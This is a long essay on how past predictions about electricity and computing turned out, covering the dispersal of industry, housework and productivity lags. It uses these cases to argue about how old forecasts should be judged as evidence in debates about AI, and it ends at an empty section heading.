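# Failed predictions of transformation and doom from electricity and computing, and what they imply for AI

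## What was predicted, and what it means for a prediction to fail

In March 1892 the British electrical engineer James Gordon promised readers of the *Nineteenth Century*, a monthly review, that electric power would make "most manual labour" unnecessary. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) includes this among dozens of similar predictions. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of economists, writers and activists, later warned President Lyndon Johnson that computer-run machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes.

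From the 1880s onward, engineers, doctors, novelists, journalists and officials made many predictions that electricity, and later the computer, would remake society or ruin it. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these forecasts. Some say that the forecasts came to nothing and that those about AI will too. Others reply that AI is different, so the old record has no bearing on it. Both sides assume that someone has already established how the old forecasts turned out, but to judge many of them, we must first decide what the forecaster said would happen and by when.

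### Electricity and computing: what they share, and their dates

Economists class electricity and computing, along with steam, as general-purpose technologies. People use these technologies across most of the economy, and the technologies keep improving and prompt further inventions in the fields that use them. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, take these three criteria from earlier work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, but add that most technologies meet each one to some degree, so the class has no clear boundary. The list of examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) even includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

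Such technologies are hard to forecast in large part because other people make those further inventions later and for their own reasons. Gooday notes that early telephone companies relayed operas to subscribers, and Edison's phonograph was at first mainly an office dictation machine. Few people at the time expected long private chats by telephone or a record industry.

Commercial supply from a central station began in the United States on 4 September 1882, when Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street station in New York. A month later the station had 59 customers, who lit about 400 lamps, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factories adopted electricity slowly. Around 1900 electric motors supplied at most about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, and the economic historian Paul David (1990) puts their share at about 50 percent roughly two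 decades later. Household supply spread over much the same years. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that nearly 70 percent of American households had electricity by 1929, and the 1940 census, the first to include a question about lighting, recorded electric light in 78.7 percent of occupied homes.

Farms were the last to get electricity. In 1935, fifty-three years after Pearl Street opened, 10.9 percent of American farms had it, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's history of its own work as a federal lending agency. Engineers had known since about 1915 how to send power a hundred miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. But a farmer who wanted a line usually had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile. The federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935, much of it to farmers' cooperatives, and by 1960 almost 97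 percent of farms had electricity, according to the Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. So a forecaster in 1890 who expected electric light in every home was right about New York decades before being right about rural Minnesota.

Computing has a shorter history. In 1946 the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, an electronic calculating machine that filled a room. During the 1950s large firms began to install mainframes, central computers that handled a whole company's accounts and records. In 1971 Intel released the 4004, the chip from which the personal computer descends, and affordable personal computers reached the shops in the 1980s. The internet grew from research networks of the late 1960s, but most of the public first encountered it in the 1990s, through the World Wide Web. Industries adopted computers unevenly. Of the 62 American industrial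 sectors that Jovanovic and Rousseau examined, six already had more than 5 percent of their capital in computer equipment and software by 1975, while others invested little in them before 1985.

These dates are less firm than they look. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, the year they give for the opening of the Niagara Falls power plant, because by then electricity supplied about one percent of horsepower in the median industry. They start the computer era in 1971, with the Intel chip. Electricity took 47 years to reach nearly 70 percent of households if the count starts in 1882, but 35 if it starts in 1894. Dating computing from the Intel chip instead of ENIAC moves the start by a quarter of a century, enough to make a forecast that looks hopelessly late look about right. The historian David Nye's essay *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the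 American Century, 2025) suggests why no single date works for electricity: it reached its various markets one after another, and the whole system took more than fifty years to build.

### False, late, misdirected, averted

Predictions described as "failed" can have quite different histories. Suppose that in 1900 an engineer in a harbour town predicts that by 1910 electric boats will carry everyone who crosses the bay. If people keep crossing by steamer and no electric craft ever replaces it, the prediction is a *false forecast*, whose stated outcome has not occurred in any form. If electric boats do take over, but in 1950, it is a *late forecast*, whose outcome occurred well after the date given or implied. If by 1910 everyone crosses a new bridge by electric tram, it is a *misdirected forecast*, whose outcome occurred through a different actor, cause or form from the one named.

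Unlike a promise, a warning can fail because people act on it. An *averted forecast* is a warning that did not come true at least partly for that reason. For example, a doctor in the same town says that the bare overhead wires will kill ten people a year, so the council buries the wires and nobody dies.

These categories need to be kept distinct. A forecast with no deadline can always be called late rather than wrong, because its defenders can keep waiting. A very distant deadline has much the same effect, as two novels of the 1880s show. John Macnie's *The Diothas* (1883) and Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) describe strikingly similar electrical utopias, with music on demand and very little work. Bellamy set his in the year 2000, so readers today can compare it with what happened, but Macnie set his in the 96th century, which is still too far off for anyone to check.

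"Misdirected" is also a generous label, because an advocate can rescue almost any prediction by stretching the word "form" far enough. In 1892 the chemist William Crookes proposed that electricians should aim to control the weather, so that rain would fall at night and the sun would shine by day, according to an unsympathetic summary by the journalist William Stead. Electric pumps now water many fields, but Crookes shouldn't get credit for that, because he wanted to change the weather. In the same article, he correctly predicted that wireless telegraphy would come soon. Each claim should therefore be judged separately, and one article is not enough to tell whether Crookes was a good forecaster.

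Averted forecasts are the hardest to judge, because calling a forecast averted means claiming that the harm would have happened if nobody had acted. The council buried its wires, but the doctor may have been wrong about the danger of bare ones. Better evidence would be a neighbouring town that heard the same warning, left its wires up and had deaths from them. Without some such comparison, anyone whose prediction of doom failed could claim that people listened. A forecast can also come true because people act on it. Hugo Gernsback, who sold radio kits and wrote stories full of electrical gadgets, reputedly inspired American engineers to build some of what he had described. Gooday treats this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, though "reputedly" is his own word and the evidence is thin.

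### Claims too vague to judge

A fifth group of predictions is too vague to be judged right or wrong. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found many of these when it studied old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or millions or billions. Another from the same year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it was unclear whether a machine that could only play chess well would count. By contrast, anyone with a table of population figures can check a 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

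To be judged, a prediction needs an outcome that an outsider could recognise, a date, and a degree of confidence. Confidence is the least obvious requirement, but without it nobody can tell how well a forecaster judged her own knowledge. A forecaster who is right half the time was badly overconfident if she called each forecast 90 percent likely, but judged her knowledge almost perfectly if she called each an even bet.

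Few of the famous predictions meet all three conditions. In May 1882 the inventor St George Lane-Fox told a London audience that a public supply would one day light their homes at "probably" a twelfth of the cost of gas. He specified an exact outcome but no date, and "probably" was his only indication of confidence. Gordon gave no year for the end of manual labour, and the committee of 1964 expected drastic change "in the very near future" while declaring that no responsible observer would try to describe its exact pace.

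Open Philanthropy allows that a vague claim can be judged fairly if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. Gordon's promise fails on any reading if he meant the working lives of his own readers, and is arguable only if he meant ours. Precise forecasts can also be hard to judge. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who tried to score it had to guess, because they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

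Gooday would object to scoring these forecasts. History, he writes, "is not in the business of awarding points for clairvoyance", and he asks why respectable engineers borrowed the methods of novelists. He finds that their motives were largely commercial. Gordon was a consultant seeking business in 1892, and A. E. Kennelly, who wrote a magazine article about the electrical household, was Edison's senior electrician. A historian asking that question has good reason not to score forecasts, but anyone who cites them as evidence about AI is already scoring them and should do so by a stated rule. Gooday's findings also affect how much a failed forecast should count. A promise written to attract customers is poor evidence of what its author expected, and even poorer evidence of what the best-informed people of the day could have foreseen.

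### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Most people encounter old predictions in collections chosen because they are funny. Such a selection can mislead even if every quotation is accurate. In articles from around 1890, Kennelly predicted electric burglar alarms, automatic control of room temperature, powered carpet sweepers and a little train to carry dishes along the dining table, while the New York writer Park Benjamin predicted wireless telephones and doctors receiving tastes and smells by telegraph. Quoting only the dish train and the telegraphed smells would give readers the opposite impression of what forecasters could do in 1890 from quoting only the carpet sweeper and the wireless telephone.

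An example with invented numbers shows how much selective memory can distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictions fail. People remember one in five of the failures, because they are amusing, but only one in a hundred of the successes, because they soon read like plain description. That leaves 60 failures and 7 successes, so about 90 percent of the remembered predictions failed, although the true failure rate was 30 percent. With different odds of being remembered, almost any true rate could produce the same impression.

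Someone who collects failed predictions can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many predictions were made in total. A failure rate is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred within a *reference class*, the set of past cases against which someone judges a new one. To find the rate, a researcher has to gather every forecast of a given kind, or a fair sample, before knowing how they came out. Researchers have tried this on a few large batches of long-range forecasts, though these studies had difficulties of their own. Open Philanthropy observes that writers more often argue from anecdote, listing a few striking hits if they think long-range forecasting is possible and a few disasters if they think it is hopeless.

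Well-known cases are a biased sample, even when a careful historian picks them, because bold claims are more likely to become famous than forecasts that next year will look much like this one. They can still refute sweeping statements, such as "the experts always see it coming", which one clear miss disproves. Following a single forecast closely can also show at which step the reasoning went wrong, which is much more useful than another list of cases.

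### Matching the evidence to the claim

Forecasts about factories and forecasts about people's nerves need different evidence. Historians can use surveys of the horsepower installed in American industry to trace the spread of the electric motor through one branch of manufacturing after another. Those surveys don't show whether electrical life wore people out. The closest evidence for that is what doctors wrote about their patients, which is a record of diagnosis as much as of illness. Old newspapers and magazines show what people predicted and when, but they are poor evidence of whether the predictions came true.

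Economic figures can also mislead. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the natural test of a promise that machines will make a country richer, but it also reflects changes other than electricity and computers. Employment statistics can make *technological unemployment*, the loss of work to machines, look either smaller or larger than it is. Total employment may hold steady while one trade disappears, so someone who fears for that trade and someone who sees no general crisis can both cite correct numbers.

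The best way to answer a narrower question is a *randomised trial*, an experiment that assigns people or schools to a treatment by chance, so that researchers can credit later differences to the treatment. A ministry can use one to learn whether a particular set of computers raised test scores over a year or two. No one can assign whole countries to computing by chance, so claims about the whole economy have to rest on weaker comparisons. Public inquiries and evaluations of government programmes can address questions that trials cannot, but the people who write them often have a stake in the findings. For example, the Rural Electrification Administration, which described how private companies neglected farmers, was the agency that took over the job.

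Even simple facts need a second source. Gooday writes that Edison's first commercial lighting ventures in New York and London failed and had closed by 1884. The Census Bureau agrees that Pearl Street, Edison's New York station, lost money at first, but reports that it had more than 500 customers in 1884, reopened eleven days after a fire in 1890, and closed in 1895, when newer plants had made it obsolete. The Bureau's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. Edison's promise of electric light for all looks like a failure within two years if Gooday's dates are right, but like a forecast that was already coming true, slowly and late, if the Bureau's are.

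## Factory and settlement records: did electricity disperse industry and revive small communities?

Between the 1880s and the 1930s, writers of very different politics predicted that electric power would thin out the industrial cities and bring work back to villages and small towns. This was a larger promise than electric light in the home because it required whole populations to move, while lighting could spread one house at a time.

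### The argument from the wire

The Spectator (1902), a conservative London weekly, argued in a June editorial that electricity would disperse industry. Coal is expensive to move, so manufacturers who ran steam engines saved money by building near a mine, which was why factories crowded into Lancashire and the Black Country. Electric current travels by wire, and experience at Niagara suggested that engineers could supply it economically up to about a hundred miles from the source. A factory fifty miles from the generator would therefore pay little more for power than one a hundred yards away. Manufacturers would no longer have a reason to cluster on the coalfields, and industry would return to the old county towns. Farmers nearby would gain customers, and villagers who had lost their trades to the city factories could run their own machines and compete.

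The editorial even expressed the hope that every country house would one day make its own current with a windmill. It acknowledged that nobody yet sold a suitable battery, because the existing ones were full of lead and lost their charge in storage.

Cheap power would not save a village workshop if a big factory could get it for even less, and large steam engines did deliver each horsepower at a lower cost than small ones. In *Fields, Factories and Workshops*, the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin (1912) cited the engineer William Unwin for the view that a central station removes the large factory's advantage, because each small workshop can buy a share of a large engine's output. Cutlers in Sheffield already did something similar without electricity, by renting rooms in buildings where one engine drove everybody's wheels. Kropotkin made exceptions for ironworks, mines and the building of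 ocean steamers, which needed hundreds of people in one place.

Kropotkin's own research, however, gave a different reason for the decline of small trades. He found that small producers in Germany, France and Russia usually failed at buying and selling. They bought materials at high prices and sold to wholesalers who colluded to keep the producers' earnings near starvation level, while a factory owner could deal directly with exporters. If that was right, electricity would remove a minor handicap and leave the main one. He accepted this, and wanted co-operatives to organise the selling and communities to own the village factory, which he called "the curse of the village" when it was privately owned.

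By 1912 Kropotkin believed that the facts had proved him right and that electric power had given small industries "a new impulse". In his figures for Belgium, he counted about 565,000 industrial workers in 1896, excluding coal miners and artisans who worked alone or with their families. Nearly half worked in establishments with fewer than fifty people. This refutes the view that small firms were about to vanish, but it cannot show that electricity revived them, because factories had barely begun to use electric motors in 1896. In textiles, the number of very small workshops had fallen from 2,293 in 1880 to 1,867.

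### Electrical utopias that kept the city

Some of the most famous electrical prophecies did not include this argument. Bellamy's *Looking Backward* is set in Boston, where its hero wakes in 2000 after 113 years to find every home electrified, poverty abolished, and the nation in charge of transport and communications. Gooday notes that Bellamy never specifies whether electricity brought about the new society or the reverse. American homes did have electricity by 2000, most of them well before then, but the equality Bellamy described had not come about.

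The inventor Elihu Thomson was more cautious. In *Future Electrical Development*, published in the *New England Magazine* in July 1892 under the name Thompson, he predicted electric trains, cheaper aluminium and electric gardening, but no great revolution in telegraphy. He reported some hope among electricians of signalling without wires through a mile or so of fog, which would help ships, but said the essential means did not yet exist. Ships began to carry wireless within about ten years.

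People on the left hoped electricity would change who owned factories, and cared less about where the factories stood. In Émile Zola's novel *Work* (1900), electric machines do nearly everything and people work four hours a day. Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's chief engineer and a socialist refugee from Germany, believed that steam had driven capitalism and electricity would drive socialism. *The Force* (Schivelbusch, 2006) reports that Lenin set up a commission in 1920 to plan the electrification of Russia and called the plan "our second Party program". Lenin wanted a dense network of power stations so that a poor farming country could industrialise, and he expected the result to be a model for socialism in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union built the stations, but its economy never became the model he described.

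King Camp Gillette, later famous for his razors, reached the opposite conclusion to Kropotkin. In *The Human Drift* (1894) he proposed a single American city, Metropolis, on and around Niagara Falls. Belt Magazine reports that he wanted the whole population of the United States, about sixty million people, to live there and work for one corporation. According to the magazine Cabinet, the plan included 15,000 miles of avenues, and the apartment blocks alone would have covered large parts of seven counties in New York State. The falls and the river would have supplied much of the power.

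Gillette's forecast was false, but his plan exposes a gap in the argument that sending power by wire would disperse industry. *The Spectator* took Niagara as evidence that industry could spread out, while Gillette saw it as a reason to bring everyone to Niagara. If power costs about the same everywhere, manufacturers can choose a site for its workers, suppliers, customers or railways, and in 1900 most of those were in cities.

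### Giant Power and Ford's villages

Americans revived the prediction on a grander scale after the First World War. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes two rival plans. A government-funded study recommended "Superpower", a single system of privately financed plants in the Northeast, each producing 60,000 to 300,000 kilowatts and linked by high-voltage lines. In 1925 Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania proposed "Giant Power", with equally large plants beside the coal mines in the west of his state. Unlike the Superpower planners, he wanted the state to devise and closely regulate the companies that built the plants, and he wanted branch lines to serve small cities and farms along the route.

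Pinchot told the legislature that electricity would reverse the growth of slums and mass factory labour. Joseph Hart, a professor and magazine editor, blamed steam, "the great centralizer", for tearing people from the land, and thought electricity would let them return. The critic Lewis Mumford argued that once each machine had its own electric motor, manufacturers would no longer need to group machines around a shared drive belt, so they could build smaller plants in pleasant places. He approvingly quoted a geographer who thought farm families might make lawn-mower parts at home.

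Pinchot's promises depended on strict regulation or public ownership. Without either, he warned, an "evil spider" of private monopoly would spread its web over the country and live off its people. Various interests opposed Giant Power and Pennsylvania never built it, so his promise of dispersed industry under public control was never tested. However, an advocate could defend any reform that failed to pass in the same way.

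Henry Ford wanted villages where people farmed for part of the year and made car parts for the rest. By 1924 he had converted old mills on and near the Rouge River, outside Detroit, into small factories with their own water power. Invention & Technology gives the number of workers at four of these factories.

| Village plant, 1924 | Workers | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Nankin | 17 men | screws and carburettor parts |
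| Plymouth | 25 men | taps and dies |
| Phoenix | 150 women | generator cutouts |
| Northville | 350 men | engine valves |

That is a total of 542 people. Ford thought even a main factory should need only 500 or 1,000. He gave the villagers time off for planting and harvest, and found them less inclined to labour agitation than workers in Detroit. He also claimed parts cost less to make in the villages than at Highland Park, his main plant. Invention & Technology judges that the villages would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects.

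Ford's experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that transmitting electricity by wire disperses industry. In the early 1920s Ford did not want a large grid. He preferred to let streams carry the power because he thought less was lost on the way than with wires. His villages also avoided the difficulty that Kropotkin had identified, because Ford's big factories took the parts they made. Ford had moved some of the work to the country but kept design, final assembly and decision-making where they were. After he died in 1947, his company closed or sold most of the village plants.

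Ford had hoped to repeat the idea on a far larger scale. In 1921 and 1922 he offered to complete and lease the government's dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. One newspaper reported that he planned a city seventy-five miles long, but Ford explained that he meant a chain of small towns. Pinchot was among the plan's critics, and the government turned Ford down.

### Who gained from long-distance current

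Long-distance transmission transformed the electrical industry by concentrating it. In eastern Pennsylvania, entrepreneurs founded about 125 power and light companies between the mid-1880s and the early 1920s, according to *Elektron* (Ausubel and Marchetti, 1997). Edison's early systems used low-voltage direct current, which lost so much energy over distance that each district needed its own company. With alternating current, engineers could use transformers to raise the voltage and send power a long way with small losses, so one large plant could replace many small ones. Mergers peaked in 1914, and by 1940 only Pennsylvania Power and Light remained. Pinchot's warning of monopoly was therefore more accurate than his promise of dispersal, although most of those mergers had already taken place when he gave it. State boards also regulated the resulting monopolies.

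The firms that made electrical equipment merged even sooner. Thomson's company joined Edison's to form General Electric in 1892, the year Thomson made his forecast. His colleague Rice recalled the merger in a filmed conversation with him, reproduced in the Edison Tech Center's *Elihu Thomson*. By the mid-1890s, General Electric and Westinghouse dominated the market and had pooled their patents, according to *After the American Century*.

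The large size of electricity suppliers does not prove that their customers were also large. Kropotkin's scheme called for a central station supplying hundreds of small workshops. The way people in cities used electricity is better evidence against him. Electric lifts and indoor lighting made tall buildings practical, and electric railways and subways carried more workers into the centre each morning. In California, companies built long transmission lines to bring power from remote areas into growing cities. Invention & Technology concludes that the visionaries expected society to adapt to the technology, but people who already had a stake in cities and large factories adapted the technology to their own ends. That explanation fits, but the outcome need not have been so deliberate. A manufacturer with customers, suppliers and trained workers nearby had good reason to stay, whether or not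 he cared about the future of the city.

The forecast of villages where farmer-craftsmen made goods for a mass market was false, but its failure does not show that small workshops could never have been viable. Kropotkin still has defenders, and the introduction to a recent edition of his book by C4SS, an anarchist think tank, argues that small shops with general-purpose electric machines could switch quickly between products for local markets and keep their overheads low. Cheap electricity was not enough to bring such an economy about, though most forecasters had written as if it would be. Kropotkin and Pinchot were partial exceptions.

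### The countryside gets power and loses people

Electricity did reach farms, and Pinchot was right that it would enter the daily life of "every man, woman and child in America". But it reached farms through federal loans and farmers' co-operatives rather than the state plan with private distributors he had imagined, so his forecast was wrong about the means. He gave no date, so it is hard to call the forecast late. The federal program had some continuity with the earlier plans, since Morris Cooke, who wrote for a magazine issue promoting them in the 1920s, later ran the Rural Electrification Administration.

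Ausubel and Marchetti put the midpoint of home electricity connections at 1920 in towns but not until 1943 on farms. They credit rural politicians with winning subsidies for lines that would otherwise have cost too much for so few customers. The share of farms with electricity rose from about one in ten in 1935 to nearly all by 1960, but official estimates of the American farm population fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 16 million in 1960.

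These two trends do not prove that electricity failed to revive the countryside, or that it drove people out, because tractors cut the need for farm labour over the same period and city wages drew people away. To learn what electricity did, a researcher has to compare places that received it with similar places that did not.

Lewis and Severnini (2020), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, compared American counties between 1930 and 1960, using the spread of large power plants to identify which counties gained access to the grid and when. In the short run, access raised farm employment, the farm population and rural property values, but had little effect on local employment outside farming. So electricity seems to have slowed the loss of people from the countryside without bringing the factories that *The Spectator* and Mumford expected. The study is limited because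 power companies did not choose sites at random, and a county that attracted a plant early may have had better prospects anyway.

A randomised trial in Kenya avoided that problem. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), Lee, Miguel and Wolfram studied 150 rural communities and offered households in a randomly chosen group of them a subsidised grid connection. Nearly everyone accepted a free connection, but few were willing to pay anything close to the full price. The newly connected families used very little electricity, and after more than a year the researchers found no meaningful improvement in their economic circumstances, health or schooling. This is strong evidence that connecting homes to the grid is not enough to transform a poor village within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about what happens over decades, or about where manufacturers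 choose to build, since the trial connected homes and could not assign factories to villages.

Suburbs came closest to the predicted dispersal, and admirers of the prophets sometimes count them as a success. Mumford had expected electricity, the car, the radio and the telephone together to break up the crowded city, so it is hard to separate their effects. Electric trams and railways let people live farther from work before most families owned a car, but only near the tracks, and they still carried passengers to the centre. Ausubel and Marchetti report that by 1940 electric service had reached 90 percent of its potential market outside rural areas, so when suburbs spread rapidly after the Second World War, a family had electricity whether it stayed in town or left. Electricity made the new houses comfortable, but it can hardly explain why people moved between places that both had it. The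 car is a better explanation, along with the roads and mortgages that made the move possible. The forecast of dispersal was at best misdirected here, because most suburban families got houses and gardens without any village workshop nearby.

### The end of housework

Forecasters also expected electricity to free women from drudgery. In 1912 Thomas Edison told *Good Housekeeping* that the housewife of the future would be "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer", according to Rutgers University's *Edison's Speculations on the Future*. He expected women to put much of their energy into wider fields.

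Joann Vanek compared American surveys in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) and found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, when electric appliances were common. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained that appliances made each task easier, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and floors, and housewives took over jobs that servants, children or outside businesses used to do. For example, Schivelbusch writes that in the nineteenth century a crew vacuumed apartments through a hose attached to a steam-powered machine as large as a garbage truck. The small electric version needed no crew, so the housewife did the job herself.

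Women's housework fell after the 1960s, while more women took paid jobs. Edison's forecast is therefore better described as late than false, though appliances were only one cause. Smaller families also meant less housework, and paid jobs left women less time to do it.

### From electricity to electronics

James Carey and John Quirk argued in *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution* (1970) that writers had once predicted electricity would decentralise industry and restore small communities, and when this did not happen, writers made the same prediction about electronics and computers. They called such claims the rhetoric of the electrical sublime, and thought both technologies had mostly strengthened central control. Invention & Technology draws a similar parallel between Ford's water-powered villages and later predictions of cottage industries connected by computer.

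If later writers inherited the idea from Kropotkin and Mumford, their failed forecasts should count as closer to one failure than to several, because they repeat the same mistaken argument. However, a forecaster who repeats it for a new machine should be able to say which of the old obstacles the machine removes, such as the difficulty of selling goods that Kropotkin described.

Gooday is kinder to the novelists and engineers of the 1880s and 1890s. He thinks their stories helped persuade ordinary householders to pay for electricity, and so helped produce the electrified homes they described, though not the shorter working hours or the equality. Bellamy sold hundreds of thousands of copies, so there was a large audience. It is harder to establish whether many of those readers wired their houses because of a novel, since gas was cheap and most households waited until electricity could compete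 with it.

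## Productivity accounts: transformations that arrived decades late

Electric power changed how manufacturers worked inside their factories, though it did not scatter those factories across the American countryside. The gains took about forty years to appear in national productivity figures. In the late 1980s, economists began to ask whether computers would also take decades to raise productivity or were less useful than people had hoped.

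### What a productivity account measures

To measure output, statisticians add up the value of what firms sell, subtract what the firms bought from one another, and use price indexes to remove inflation. Labour productivity, which they calculate from this total, can rise because employers bought more machines, or because firms got more out of the machines and hours they already had. Economists separate these two causes with a calculation called growth accounting:

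growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labour and capital combined. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, capital per hour grows by 3 percent, and capital earns a third of income, then extra capital explains one percentage point of the growth and TFP the other. Economists infer TFP growth from what remains after they have counted the inputs, so it includes better technology and management, but also any errors in the data.

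Suppose a new technology cuts costs by 20 percent in activities that make up 5 percent of output. The economy saves 20 percent of 5 percent, so overall productivity rises by about 1 percent. Once those activities make up half of output, the saving is 20 percent of 50 percent, or 10 percent. The saving is larger because people use the technology for more of the economy's work, even though the technology is no better.

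New technologies tend to spread slowly at first and then faster. If this one goes from 5 to 10 percent of output in its first decade and from 10 to 50 percent in its second, it adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in the first decade and about 0.8 in the second. A recession or a revised price index can hide a tenth of a point, so the early figures look flat even though every firm that adopted the technology cut its costs by a fifth.

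### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which stood in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Devine (1983) used engineers' reports from the period in *From Shafts to Wires* to trace how manufacturers replaced this system in three steps.

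Factory owners began by replacing the steam engine and changing little else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, electric motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts as before. Printers and cloth makers liked the clean, steady power, but their factories worked much as they had under steam.

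During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. A department could now run late or shut down without affecting the others, and managers could put related machines together in one shop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

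The last step was "unit drive", with a separate motor for every machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because together the separate motors often had five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the whole group. The group motor needed to handle only the average load, since the machines rarely all worked hard at once, but each separate motor had to handle its own machine's peak.

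Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could lift materials where belts used to run. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the resulting single-storey factories, where materials moved in a line from one machine to the next with less carrying back and forth.

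Devine estimates that driving the machines probably accounted for about a twentieth of the total cost of production, so a manufacturer who cut that cost by 20 percent would save only 1 percent overall. Electricity could make a large difference only by improving the rest of production, which unit drive let managers reorganise. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from factories that had raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Owners who were pleased with their motors were probably more willing to report results, so the average gain may have been smaller. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

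### Forty years of motors, ten years of growth

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives the horsepower of each type of drive and an index of output per hour, which together show how far productivity lagged behind the adoption of motors.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour in US manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
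|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose tenfold, but output per hour grew by only about 1.2 percent a year. It had grown faster in the previous twenty years, when steam and water still supplied nearly all the power. An observer in 1919 could reasonably have concluded that electricity did little for productivity. In the 1920s, however, output per hour grew by more than 5 percent a year.

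The most likely explanation is that most early motors turned shafts. Many manufacturers also added motors without scrapping their engines, and the steam horsepower that drove machinery directly grew by half between 1899 and 1909. Unit drive became common only after the First World War. Devine inferred that date because nobody had kept comprehensive records of which drive systems factories used. His evidence was that engineers were still debating the merits of group drive in 1926, toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines around motors, and many small factories could not buy power until the electric utilities expanded. The electric share in the table also overstates how much of the work motors did in the 1920s, because unit drive needed so much spare capacity.

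In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why productivity was disappointing despite rapid innovation in computing. He argued that a long delay was normal for a technology that required people to rebuild their workplaces, but cautioned against taking the parallel between dynamos and computers too literally.

His later work with the historian Gavin Wright explains why the owners waited. A factory built for steam could run for decades, and it rarely paid to abandon one that still worked. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built new plants that they could design around unit drive. David and Wright estimate that annual TFP growth in American manufacturing was less than 1 percent for some three decades, then jumped to more than 5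 percent between 1919 and 1929.

They also checked whether one or two booming industries had produced the jump. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger had compared widespread growth to yeast, which raises the whole loaf, and growth in scattered industries to mushrooms. David and Wright conclude that growth in the 1920s was like yeast, as one would expect if a single technology was changing all kinds of factories.

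The labor market was changing at the same time as electrification. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, until war and then new laws stopped the flow. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier, so employers had more reason to hire carefully and keep their workers. David and Wright give this change much of the credit, but its effect is hard to separate from that of electrification because the owner of a new plant in 1925 might have adopted electric motors, an assembly line and stricter hiring together.

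### Doubts about the electrical pattern

The productivity surge began almost forty years after Edison opened Pearl Street, but less than ten years after utilities started selling cheap power to factories. If the price of power was the main obstacle, manufacturers reacted quite quickly once it fell, and slow reorganisation explains less of the delay than David suggested.

The pattern may also have been peculiar to the United States. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus from electrification. This seriously weakens the case for treating the American 1920s as a rule. European manufacturers may have had less opportunity to build new plants in those years. If so, electricity's effect depended on circumstances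 that no forecaster could take for granted.

Electricity's reach across industries is disputed too. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents from the 1920s. If electricity had prompted inventions everywhere, later patents in many fields should have cited electrical patents, but those citations came from a narrower range of fields than citations of chemical patents. Citations are an imperfect test because they miss changes that weren't patented, such as a manufacturer rearranging his machines after buying electric motors.

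Harald Edquist and Magnus Henrekson gave David more support in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (2006). They found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and computing alike. Three cases are few, though, and historians chose all three because they eventually succeeded, which leaves out technologies that never had an effect on productivity.

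### Solow's computers

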